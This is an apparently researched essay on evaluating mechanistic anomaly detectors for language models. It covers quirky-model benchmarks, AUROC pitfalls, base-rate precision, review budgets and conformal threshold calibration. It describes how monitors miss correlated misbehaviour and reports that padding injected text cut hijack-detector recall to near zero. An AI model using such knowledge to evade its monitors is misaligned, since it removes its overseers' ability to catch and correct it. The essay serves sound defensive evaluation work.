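When the normal test examples also have new names, an unfamiliar name no longer identifies an example as anomalous. Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. The extra names made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition, and often much worse. The probe-based method also did significantly worse in EleutherAI's tests, although a good probe for the answer ought to ignore the name. The scores fell because the normal examples had become less like the trusted set, while Bob's rules stayed the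 same.

The shortcut may remain in a weaker form. Fine-tuning covered both groups of names, so the model had to learn which names belong together. Its activations may reflect that grouping regardless of how it answers the question.

### Whether the Bob examples were anomalous

An AUROC of 0.5 shows a failure of the detector only if the model really did treat Bob's questions differently.

Johnston and colleagues say that for this reason they excluded modular addition and Authors (a dataset about who wrote which book) for Mistral, and SciQ, Hemisphere and Authors for Llama. But their appendix gives scores for all of these except Authors, and the averages include those scores. Llama's mean of 0.791 for quantum entropy is exactly the average of its ten scores in the appendix, including those for SciQ and Hemisphere. Mistral's 0.936 is the average of nine scores, including the one for modular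 addition.

The list of datasets on which Llama did not learn to treat the characters differently also varies, since the results section of the same paper adds NLI. EleutherAI's second update supports adding NLI. It measures quirkiness by how much better each character's answers fit that character's own labels than the other's, and takes the smaller of the two differences. This score was below zero for Llama on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere, so at least one character was not behaving as intended on each of them.

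Excluding SciQ and Hemisphere raises Llama's quantum-entropy mean from 0.791 to 0.862, and excluding NLI as well raises it to 0.904. The published mean may understate the detector's performance, because the model may never have produced the anomalies that the detector appears to miss on these datasets.

However, the detectors still did worse on Llama. Both models learned the quirky behaviour and have quantum-entropy scores on addition, subtraction, multiplication, Population and Sentiment. Across these five tasks, Mistral averages 0.995 and Llama 0.865. Both models score 1.000 on all three arithmetic tasks, so the gap comes entirely from Population (1.000 against 0.538) and Sentiment (0.975 against 0.789). Llama's results on these two tasks are the clearest cases of the detectors missing real anomalies. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour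 that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

A further measurement helps to explain the poor results on Llama. For each layer, EleutherAI took the average activations for Alice and for Bob, and divided the squared distance between them by the total variance of the activations:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

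Llama had a lower S than Mistral. In the paper, no detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where S was above 0.1, though SciQ was an exception. Computing S requires labelled anomalies, so S can help an evaluator understand a score but isn't useful to a deployer.

Modular addition on Mistral has the opposite problem, since the model showed little quirkiness but the online detectors averaged 0.878 and quantum entropy reached 1.000. If the model used the same rule for both characters, the detectors were separating two groups of names, and the AUROC counted false alarms as successes. But the model may have processed the Bob questions differently without much effect on its answers. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, so an evaluator should report, with each AUROC, how strongly the model's behaviour changed.

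### When the correct answers change

Hard questions may differ from easy ones in ways other than difficulty, such as how often the correct label is "true". In the original version of Population, the question is whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants. The easiest questions are about the largest cities, so the correct answer is always yes. Mallen and colleagues left Population out of their anomaly-detection results because its easy subset contained only "true" labels. Johnston and colleagues kept it to see how the detectors would perform. In their version, all of Alice's easy examples were true and none of her test examples were. In SciQ, over 99% of the easy examples were true and over 99% of the test examples were false. Johnston and colleagues call the shift extreme and unintended.

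A label shift of this kind can make the anomalies look more normal than the normal examples. Suppose a detector responds only to the answer, and gives every "no" the same high score and every "yes" the same low score, because the trusted set contains almost no examples of "no". Alice answers no to every test question. Bob also answers no when he agrees with her, so those examples tie with hers. When he disagrees he answers yes, and his examples score lower than all of hers. If he disagrees on a share d of the questions, then

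$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1-d}{2}$$

AUROC is 0.5 on the questions where the characters agree and 0 where they disagree. With d at 40%, it is 0.30 overall.

The SciQ results for Mistral in EleutherAI's first update partly match this pattern:

| Detector on SciQ | All questions | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis along top directions, activations | 0.367 | 0.496 | 0.195 |
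| Local outlier factor, probe shift (all layers joined) | 0.444 | 0.551 | 0.123 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | 0.619 | 0.520 | 0.296 |
| Quantum entropy, activations (offline) | 0.637 | 0.539 | 0.881 |

The third row shows why one should look at the parts separately. The detector was close to chance on one group of questions and well below chance on the other, although its overall AUROC of 0.619 suggests it is weak but useful. The overall AUROC can be higher than both parts because it also compares Bob's examples from one group with Alice's from the other. For example, these comparisons would raise the overall AUROC if Bob's test set contained more questions from the group that the detector scored higher.

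Label shift cannot be the whole explanation, though. Population has an equally extreme shift, and on Mistral the Mahalanobis detector in the same update scored 1.000 on it, both where the characters agreed and where they disagreed. EleutherAI's plots of a middle layer suggest why. The activations for Alice and Bob differed along one main direction, and those for easy and hard questions differed along another. The normal test examples were away from the trusted ones, but the Bob examples were further away. Despite the perfect AUROC, a threshold fixed on the easy questions could still flag many of Alice's hard ones. Some scores on Sentiment were also well below 0.5, although it had no label shift of that size.

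Reversing the scores, the remedy that Hand mentions for an AUROC below 0.5, does not work in general for anomaly detectors. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Testing the Test*, a study of a common type of image benchmark in which each class in turn serves as the anomaly and all the others count as normal. They applied three standard detectors to three datasets, using both raw pixels and a compressed representation of each image. With the compressed version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, half of the combinations of detector and held-out class had an AUROC below 0.5. Random noise would also put about half below 0.5, but only 3% of the combinations were within 0.05 of chance, so most of these inversions were not noise.

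This happened because images from a held-out class often lay in a region crowded with normal images, while some normal images lay far from the rest. A detector based on distance or density then gives the anomalies lower scores. Reversing the scores would improve detection for that class but worsen it for others. Likewise, reversing a detector to improve its SciQ score would ruin its performance on addition.

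Ascárate and colleagues propose a check to run before trusting such a benchmark. It measures the share of each example's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class, averaged over the dataset. In raw pixels, the average was 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), where 3% of the AUROCs were below 0.5, and 0.76 for CIFAR-10, where 43% were. Their experiments did not include language models or a change in difficulty between the trusted and test data. The check could be run on a quirky model's activations, but a low value would not rule out a label shift like the one in SciQ.

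### Christiano's two kinds of false positive

New names and harder questions are fairly mild changes, since the model should still answer Alice's questions in the usual way. In the appendix to his Alignment Research Center post, Christiano distinguishes false positives on familiar inputs from a more serious kind, where the model does something legitimate for a new reason.

The first kind follows from his proposed method. Bad mechanisms such as camera tampering might occasionally occur even in the trusted data, so he chooses a small number ε that is larger than their total share. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour could be the complete set of good ones. The detector treats a new prediction as suspicious if at least one such set fails to explain it.

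The drawback is that a good mechanism may be as rare as the bad ones. Christiano imagines setting ε at one in a billion when the diamond's stable appearance depends on a billion equally important mechanisms. An input that relies on just one of them would then look the same as tampering. He considers these errors mild and manageable. One could choose a smaller ε, or ask the AI for plans whose mechanisms occur about as often as they normally do.

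The second kind is much more severe. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted examples. Later a robber tries, and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data, so the detector may "work too well", in Christiano's words, and flag the defence just as it would flag camera tampering.

He suggests a possible remedy using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody comes or the AI stops the robber, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there. If a robber tampers with each sensor separately, the readings have no such common cause. A detector could look for this common cause and accept anything that leads to it. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of what counts as an explanation.

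Christiano also thinks that flagging every unfamiliar situation may be acceptable in some applications, such as watching for a deceptive model, if people then examine the flagged cases. On this view, the clever defence is correctly flagged. But reviewing it still takes time, and anyone who publishes a false-positive rate should state whether it includes such cases.

Fresh examples from the same source as the trusted set can measure false positives on familiar behavior. Measuring false positives on new, legitimate behavior requires cases in which the model reaches a good result by a legitimate method that the trusted set lacks. The quirky datasets have no such cases, because their normal examples all come from characters for whom the model should answer correctly. Even a perfect score on them would therefore be little evidence of how a detector treats new, legitimate solutions.

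### Which groups to include and report

Researchers working on image classifiers faced a similar problem. A detector of unfamiliar objects should not flag a blurred photograph of a dog, because it still shows a dog. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), earlier benchmarks either left such images out or counted them as anomalies. Detectors that had performed well did significantly worse when the test included these images as normal examples.

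In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) standardized a test that adds corrupted images, images in other artistic styles and newly collected photographs to the normal examples. The anomalies stay the same, so any fall in the score comes from the added normal examples. These additions were a significant challenge for all the detectors they tested.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) goes further by looking only at altered images that the classifier still gets right. All seven detectors in the study rejected correctly classified images significantly more often when the images were altered. This restriction is also useful for quirky models. If the model gets one of Alice's hard questions wrong, it may have processed the question unusually, and the detector may be right to flag it.

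For a quirky model, an evaluator could vary the unfamiliar features one at a time:

| Normal group | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Fresh easy questions, trusted names | only the particular question |
| Easy questions, new names | the name |
| Hard questions, trusted names | the difficulty |
| Hard questions, new names | the name and the difficulty |
| Questions whose correct answer is rare in the trusted set | the answer |
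| Correct answers by a new, valid method | the mechanism |

EleutherAI's first update already describes a split that matches the first group. Johnston and colleagues' normal test examples belong to the fourth group, and in Population and SciQ they also belong to the fifth, so it is hard to tell which change caused a low score. The last group would need new work. Researchers might train a model to use a different but valid method for a third character, and would have to confirm that it does.

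The evaluator should then apply the same threshold to every group and report a false-positive rate for each. One overall rate can hide a serious problem, as in this invented example:

| Normal group | FPR | Share of normal examples in use | Contribution to overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Hard | 2% | 8% | 0.16% |
| New but legitimate | 40% | 2% | 0.80% |
| All | | 100% | 1.05% |

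A test with only familiar examples would give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about a tenth of the rate in use, while one with equal numbers from each group would give 14%. With the separate rates, a deployer can calculate the overall rate for a different mix of inputs and see that about three-quarters of the false alarms would come from the model's new, legitimate solutions.

An evaluator can make any detector's overall rate look bad by adding strange enough examples. Reporting a separate rate for each group lets readers ignore a group they think is irrelevant without changing the other figures. Choosing the groups before seeing the scores also gives the evaluator less freedom to favour a particular detector.

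For the anomalous examples, an evaluation should report recall separately for questions where Bob gives a wrong answer and questions where his answer matches Alice's, since a person might catch the wrong answers without a detector. Results also depend on how different the anomalies are from the normal examples. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.69 when the anomalies were digits, textures and scenes, and 0.59 when they were photographs of objects much like the normal ones. The benchmark also leaves out two older image sets because visible processing artefacts made their anomalies trivial to detect.

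## Setting a false-alarm budget from the base rate

After an evaluator measures the false-positive rate on a realistic mix of normal examples, a deployer has to decide whether it is low enough, given how rare anomalies are and what happens when the detector flags something. Even a 1% rate can mean more than 160 false alarms for every anomaly caught.

### From base rate to precision

Suppose a company runs a model on a million episodes a day, where an episode is one complete task or conversation, and 100 of them are anomalous. The base rate is 0.01%. At one threshold, an anomaly detector has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 60 anomalies, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal episodes, or about 10,000. Only about 0.6% of the episodes it flags are anomalous.

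With a stricter threshold, recall falls to 30% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The detector now catches 30 anomalies and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 2.9%.

The same calculation works for any base rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F. Among N episodes there are πRN true alarms and (1 − π)FN false ones. N cancels, and precision P is

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

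It is sometimes easier to think in odds:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that an episode is anomalous by R/F, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is 300 at the stricter threshold, which raises the odds from about 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100, and 60 at the looser one. Improving recall helps much less than reducing false alarms, because recall cannot exceed 100%, while the false-positive rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. With a false-positive rate of 1%, even a detector that caught all 100 anomalies would have a precision of about 1%.

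Solving for F gives the largest false-positive rate that a target precision allows:

$$F_{\max} = \frac{\pi R\,(1-P)}{(1-\pi)\,P}$$

Say the company wants at least one flag in ten to be real and expects a recall of 50%. The detector would catch 50 anomalies, so it could raise at most 450 false alarms out of 999,900, a false-positive rate of about 0.045%. The recall in the formula must be measured at that same strict threshold, so a detector that reaches 50% recall only at a false-positive rate of 1% does not qualify. On the ROC plot, the detector's curve must have a point on or above the straight line from the origin with a slope of 1,111.

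### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone worked on mechanistic anomaly detection. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, and counted every ten records as one event. Two of the 100,000 daily events are then intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%.

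The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

For the imaginary site, he calculated that a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would give a precision of 66% if the system detected every intrusion, and 58% if it detected 70% of them. At 1 in 1,000, the system would raise 100 false alarms a day and have a precision of about 2% at best. He thought a security officer would stop paying attention by that point. He concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system, and that one should judge their number against the number of intrusions one expects to detect.

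He then compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors' false-positive rates were at least ten times too high, but some other systems came close, including the best entrant in a trial for the US defence research agency DARPA. He had been more pessimistic in an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), where he doubted that even systems looking for known types of attack could meet the requirement. But he suspected that the DARPA trial had varied the attacks between training and testing without varying the normal traffic. If so, it would have missed false alarms on new, harmless activity, as a test on Alice's easy questions would.

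Axelsson assumed his base rate and called the assumption subjective. He also acknowledged that the choice of unit matters. Suppose a detector scores each of 50 steps in an episode and flags the episode if any step exceeds the threshold. If false alarms at different steps are independent, a rate of 0.1% per step becomes 4.9% per episode. In the company's million episodes, that would be about 49,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 0.1% per episode. A budget and a published false-positive rate therefore have to use the same unit.

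Erbacher (2022) writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that there still doesn't seem to be a clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate is.

### Precision on a benchmark

Benchmarks usually contain far more anomalies than a deployment would. Johnston and colleagues, for instance, explicitly drop the assumption that anomalies are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors of compromised or anomalous behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. In test sets containing both normal and anomalous examples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

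Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors of their own. One had an AUROC of 0.879 and, at a threshold fixed on training data, a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. On a test set with nearly equal numbers of attacked and normal runs, those rates imply a precision of about 80%. If 2% of runs were attacked, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true alarm. If 0.1% were attacked, precision would be 0.4%.

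*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies a detector closer to those used for MAD. The detector combines the distance of an agent's activations from those in trusted successful runs, the distance of the run's text from trusted text, and a check for tool errors. Of 165 test runs, 144 were failures. The next table gives the precision in the test and at lower failure rates. The last column extends the paper's calculation to the company's base rate.

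| FPR | Recall | Precision in the test (87% failures) | If 5% fail | If 1% fail | If 0.01% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.2% | 97.8% | 25% | 6% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 57.6% | 98.8% | 38% | 10% | 0.12% |

With only 21 successful runs, a false-positive rate of about 5% means one false alarm. A second false alarm would roughly halve the precision in the last column.

This kind of projection assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when anomalies become rarer, but they may not, since the normal examples in deployment can differ from those in the test. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult. A projected precision therefore means little unless the evaluator says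 which normal examples it is based on.

Even a test with no false alarms can be consistent with a wide range of true false-positive rates. A text classifier in the same study flagged none of the 825 normal runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Over a million episodes, that rate would produce about 4,000 false alarms, nearly nine times the 450 that the company can accept.

Some papers use "false-positive rate" for a different quantity. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors came from safe runs, and called this a high false-positive rate. In the terms used here, that share is one minus precision. It depends on how many runs in the test were unsafe, so one can't compare it with a false-positive-rate limit such as 0.045%.

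### What a flag triggers

A deployer can tolerate many more false alarms if each one has only minor consequences. The figures below are invented for the company with a million episodes a day.

| What happens after a flag | What the company can tolerate | Largest FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Discard a training episode | losing 50,000 normal episodes a day | 5% |
| Have a person review the episode | 480 flags a day | about 0.05% |
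| Shut the system down | one false shutdown every ten days | 0.00001% |

**Discarding training examples** is the least burdensome action if data is plentiful. The looser threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would remove 1% of the company's normal episodes and 60 of the 100 anomalies. A precision of 0.6% would not be a major problem. However, the discarded episodes would not be a random sample of normal episodes. In the invented example at the end of the last section, the detector flagged 40% of new but legitimate solutions, and discarding those could stop the model from learning them.

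Human reviewers can check only a limited number of flags. If a review takes ten minutes, ten people working eight hours can do 480 a day. The looser threshold would require about 210 people and the stricter one about 21. On average, reviewers would examine 168 flags per real anomaly at the looser threshold and 34 at the stricter one. These averages understate the extra work of loosening the threshold, which finds 30 more anomalies but adds about 9,000 reviews, or 300 for each additional anomaly. Loosening it is worthwhile only if catching one more anomaly justifies more than 300 reviews.

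People may also stop taking flags seriously if too many are false. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, Axelsson's site would have had only about 100 alarms a day, which a person might have time to check, but he expected a precision of 2% to destroy that person's trust. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because there were no such experiments in computer security. He also mentions old security advice that a burglar should attack an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

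Others accept more false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers had expected, because they had not allowed for the base rate. They still preferred to have analysts sift through the alarms, since a stricter detector might miss real attacks. This makes sense if the analysts have enough time and keep examining each alarm carefully. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive for a security team, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

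Shutting a system down requires the lowest false-positive rate. Even with the stricter threshold, the company's detector would trigger about 1,000 false shutdowns a day. Reducing that to one every ten days would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10 million, which no ordinary test set can establish. In practice, someone would have to confirm a flag before the shutdown, unless waiting was more dangerous than a false alarm.

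In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano describes two cases where shutting a system down and retraining it on the flagged example would not be enough. A temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the flagged example well enough to train on it, a problem that a more accurate detector would not solve.

### When low recall is enough

A detector that misses most anomalies can still expose a model that misbehaves repeatedly. If it catches each attempt with probability R, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in k attempts is

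$$1-(1-R)^k$$

If detections are independent, a detector with 30% recall has an 83% chance of catching at least one of five attempts and a 99% chance of catching at least one of 13. Developers may not need to catch every attempt if they can learn from one confirmed case and retrain the model.

The calculation fails if the misses are correlated. In the extreme case, a detector always catches 30% of the kinds of misbehaviour and never catches the rest. The chance of catching at least one of five attempts of the same kind is then 30%, the same as for a single attempt. In a milder case, recall is 50% for half of the kinds and 10% for the other half. Average recall is again 30%, and the chance of catching at least one of five attempts of the same kind is 69%.

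Correlated misses are likely when someone tries to evade the detector. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text the attacker had planted in each hijacked run. This reduced the recall of their 0.879-AUROC detector from 77.1% to 3.3%, and another detector's from 68.2% to zero. They did not check whether the longer text would still have hijacked the agents. Correlated misses can also occur without an adversary. On Llama, quantum entropy separated the Population anomalies from normal examples barely better than chance, so repeating those questions would have helped little at a strict threshold.

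Reviewers also have to find the real attempts among the flags. At the stricter threshold, the flag for a real attempt is one of about 1,030 that day. If reviewers examine only half of the flags, the effective recall is 15%, and the chance of finding at least one of five attempts falls from 83% to 56%.

Checking more episodes per account also increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the company groups its episodes by user account, with 100 episodes per account, and investigates every account with at least one flag. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and with independent errors, it would investigate 9.5% of entirely normal accounts. Requiring two flags would reduce this to about 0.5%, but the chance of catching an account with five anomalous episodes would drop from 83% to 47%.

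If a single event can cause the harm, the relevant figure is the recall on that event. An agent that needs to copy a secret file only once has a 70% chance of evading a detector with 30% recall. The 83% chance of detection would apply if the agent had to complete five separate steps, the detector had an independent chance to catch each one, and somebody acted on the flag before the last step. Johnston and colleagues conclude that MAD may be effective in low-stakes applications, but high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better evaluations.

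### Checking flagged episodes a second time

A cheap detector can screen every episode and pass the flagged ones to a slower, more accurate check. Suppose the screen has a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 90%, and the follow-up check has a false-positive rate of 2% and a recall of 80%. If their errors are independent, one can multiply the rates:

| | FPR | Recall | False alarms | Anomalies caught | Precision |
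|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 5% | 90% | about 50,000 | 90 | 0.2% |
| Screen, then follow-up | 0.1% | 72% | about 1,000 | 72 | 6.7% |

The combination raises as many false alarms as the company's original detector did at the stricter threshold, but catches 72 anomalies instead of 30. The follow-up check runs on only about 5% of the episodes, so it can use 20 times the resources per episode of a check that runs on all of them, for the same total. Wheat and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in factories, where an automated screen reduces the work for human inspectors.

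The errors may well not be independent. A normal episode that looks strange to the screen may also look strange to the follow-up check. The false-positive rate that matters is the share of the screen's false alarms that the follow-up check also flags:

$$F_{\text{both}} = F_{\text{screen}} \times P(\text{follow-up flags} \mid \text{normal, screen flagged})$$

If this share is 20% instead of 2%, the combined false-positive rate is 1%, and the reviewers again have 10,000 false alarms a day. In the worst case, the screen flags every normal episode that the follow-up check would flag, so the combined rate is 2%, or 20,000 false alarms a day.

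Dependence between the two checks affects recall much less than it affects false alarms. The screen misses 10 of the 100 anomalies and the follow-up check would miss 20, so recall is between 70% and 80%, depending on how many misses they share. The number of false alarms can be anything from zero to 20,000. An evaluator should therefore worry more about shared false alarms than shared misses.

Naagarajan and Streif measured how much two of their signals overlapped on 144 real failures, with each threshold set for a false-positive rate of 10%. The activation signal caught 80 failures and the text signal caught 90. Both signals caught 62 and both missed 36, compared with the 50 and 24 expected if they were independent. Their misses were positively correlated even though the signals came from different kinds of data. The study's 21 successful runs were too few to measure the overlap in false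 alarms.

A second, similar MAD detector is probably a worse follow-up check than one based on other evidence, such as an investigation of what the agent actually did, because it is more likely to repeat the first detector's mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found that two scores computed from the same activations tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This doesn't show directly that the scores flag the same normal examples, but it gives little reason to assume that their false alarms are independent.

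An evaluator can measure the combined false-alarm rate by running both checks on the same normal examples and counting those that both flag. With 10,000 normal examples, the screen would produce about 500 false alarms, enough to estimate roughly how many the follow-up check removes. Testing the follow-up check on a fresh random sample of normal examples would give its 2% false-alarm rate, but the rate may be much higher on the unusual normal examples that the screen flags.

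If the combination instead flags an episode whenever either check does, and the checks' errors are independent, recall rises to 98% and the false-positive rate to 6.9%. This false-positive rate exceeds even the 5% that the company can tolerate when it discards training episodes.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Nobody can say how often a future model will produce mechanistic anomalies, and even in established industries the rates vary widely. Wheat and colleagues list production datasets with anomaly rates of 0.6% for parts on a Bosch production line, 1% for hard drives and 30% for faults in a plant. An evaluator can report recall and the false-positive rate as measured, then give the precision over a range of base rates:

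| Base rate | Precision at 1% FPR, 60% recall | Precision at 0.1% FPR, 30% recall | Largest FPR for 10% precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (typical benchmark) | 98% | 99.7% | no limit |
| 1% | 38% | 75% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 23% | 0.45% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 0.045% |
| 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.0045% |

When anomalies are rare, cutting the base rate tenfold cuts the permitted false-positive rate about tenfold. Abbasi and colleagues used a range from 1% to 10%, and the size of their test sets determined the lower end. A wider range would suit MAD, where real anomalies might be much rarer.

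Calculating these values from the full test set is better than deleting anomalies to reach the desired base rate. Abbasi and colleagues deleted anomalies in an earlier version of their study. For one detector at a 2% attack rate, this made the uncertainty interval for the area under the precision-recall curve about 2.5 times as wide as when they kept all the attacks and reweighted them. Offline detectors are an exception because their scores depend on the batch, so an evaluator has to run them again at each base rate.

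A deployer can limit the number of flags without knowing the base rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the company will get about 1,000 flags a day whether there are 100 anomalies or none. This is why Naagarajan and Streif recommend choosing the threshold from the number of alerts a team can handle. If the resulting precision is too low over most of the plausible range of base rates, the company needs a better detector or a follow-up check.

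Reviewers can learn almost nothing about the base rate from the number of flags, however. If the stricter threshold catches 30 anomalies, the total rises from about 1,000 to 1,030, but the number of false alarms ordinarily varies by about 32 through chance alone. They can learn more by reviewing the flags. If they find no real anomalies among a day's flags, they can be about 95% confident that there were fewer than ten that day, provided that they would recognise an anomaly and that the detector catches each one independently with a probability of 30%. If the real anomalies are of a kind that the detector never catches, reviewers learn nothing about how many there were from finding none.

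## Setting the threshold on trusted data

A deployer who has chosen a false-positive rate, say 0.1%, still has to find the score threshold that produces it. Without labelled anomalies, the threshold has to come from the trusted examples. Whether the rate holds in deployment depends on how many trusted examples there are and how closely they resemble the normal examples the detector will process.

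### Fitting, calibrating and checking

Suppose the deployer has 10,000 trusted examples and wants a false-positive rate of 1%.

1. Divide the examples at random into a fitting set of 4,500, a calibration set of 2,500 and a checking set of 3,000.
2. Fit the detector on the fitting set. For a Mahalanobis detector, this means computing the mean and the covariance matrix. Any choice of layer or features also belongs in this step.
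3. Score the calibration set and rank the scores.
4. Put the threshold at the 25th-highest calibration score, so that the detector flags anything above it.
5. Apply the threshold to the checking set and count the false alarms.

Examples from the same episode should go into the same set, because they tend to resemble each other. If the 2,500 calibration examples are 50 steps from each of 50 episodes, they provide much less information about new episodes than 2,500 examples from separate episodes would. If the deployer moves the threshold after seeing the result of step 5, the checking set has become calibration data, and a new check needs fresh examples.

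### The conformal p-value

Step 4 is a simple case of conformal inference, a family of methods that add a statistical guarantee to the scores of any model. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to outlier detection. Each new example gets a p-value, computed from its own score and the n calibration scores:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{n+1}$$

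If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The detector flags the example if p is no greater than the target rate, so it would flag this one at a target of 1% but not at 0.1%. For a new normal example and any target α, the guarantee is

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

This follows from counting ranks. If the new example is normal, it is another draw from the same source as the calibration examples. Its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top k is k/(n + 1). Ties can only lower the chance of a flag. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector, so a useless detector would also raise false alarms at the same rate while catching hardly any anomalies.

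The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration examples and the new normal example would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. The guarantee would not cover the quirky benchmark, because its easy and hard questions are not exchangeable with each other.

The chance that an example is anomalous depends on the base rate and recall as well as its p-value, so a p-value of 0.1% does not mean a 99.9% chance of an anomaly. For the company with a million episodes a day, that chance was only 2.9% at the stricter threshold.

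The number of calibration examples, n, limits how low the target false-positive rate can be. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector needs at least 99 examples to flag anything at a target of 1%, and at least 999 at 0.1%. The company's limit of 0.045% would require 2,222.

### How much the true rate varies

The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a deployer usually has only one. Bates and colleagues point out that a guarantee that holds on average across researchers with different data may not satisfy any one of them. If the calibration set happens to contain unusually few high scores, the threshold will be too low for every example the detector scores afterwards.

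The size of this error has a known distribution. With n calibration scores and no ties, let k be (n + 1)α rounded down. The true false-positive rate then follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For 2,500 calibration examples this gives Beta(25, 2476) at a target of 1% and Beta(2, 2499) at 0.1%:

| Target FPR | Threshold | Average true FPR | Middle 90% of true FPRs | Chance of exceeding the target |
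|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25th-highest score | 1.00% | 0.70% to 1.35% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 2nd-highest score | 0.08% | 0.014% to 0.19% | 29% |

At the 0.1% target, the company could get from about 140 to 1,900 false alarms a day, depending on two calibration scores. If its reviewers can check only 480 flags a day, the false alarms alone could be well within their capacity or about four times it. The relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration examples and α is the target false-positive rate, so a 0.1% target needs about 25,000 examples to be as precise as a 1% target is with 2,500.

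The threshold can also include a safety margin. Setting it at the 17th-highest of the 2,500 scores instead of the 25th gives about 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is below 1%, and lowers the average rate to 0.68%. The same confidence isn't possible for a 0.1% target with 2,500 scores, because even a threshold at the highest score has an 8% chance of flagging more than 0.1% of normal examples.

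These figures assume that the deployer fixed the target in advance. A deployer who picks a threshold after looking at the scores needs a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, which Bates and colleagues provide. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, their bound raises a p-value of about 2.5% to 3.8%, and the smallest possible p-value, 0.1%, to 0.46%. For a threshold fixed in advance at the highest score, the corresponding bound would be 0.23%.

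The company can also use conformal p-values to target a precision without knowing the base rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m examples from low to high, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rq/m, and flags the first r examples. Here q is the tolerable share of false alarms among the flags. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false alarms at or below q, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If the company wants one flag in ten to be real, q is 90%. With 50 detectable anomalies among a million episodes, the procedure would flag about 500 episodes, with a p-value cutoff of about 0.045%, the same limit calculated from the base rate. This guarantee, too, is an average over calibration sets and requires exchangeability.

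### How many normal examples a check needs

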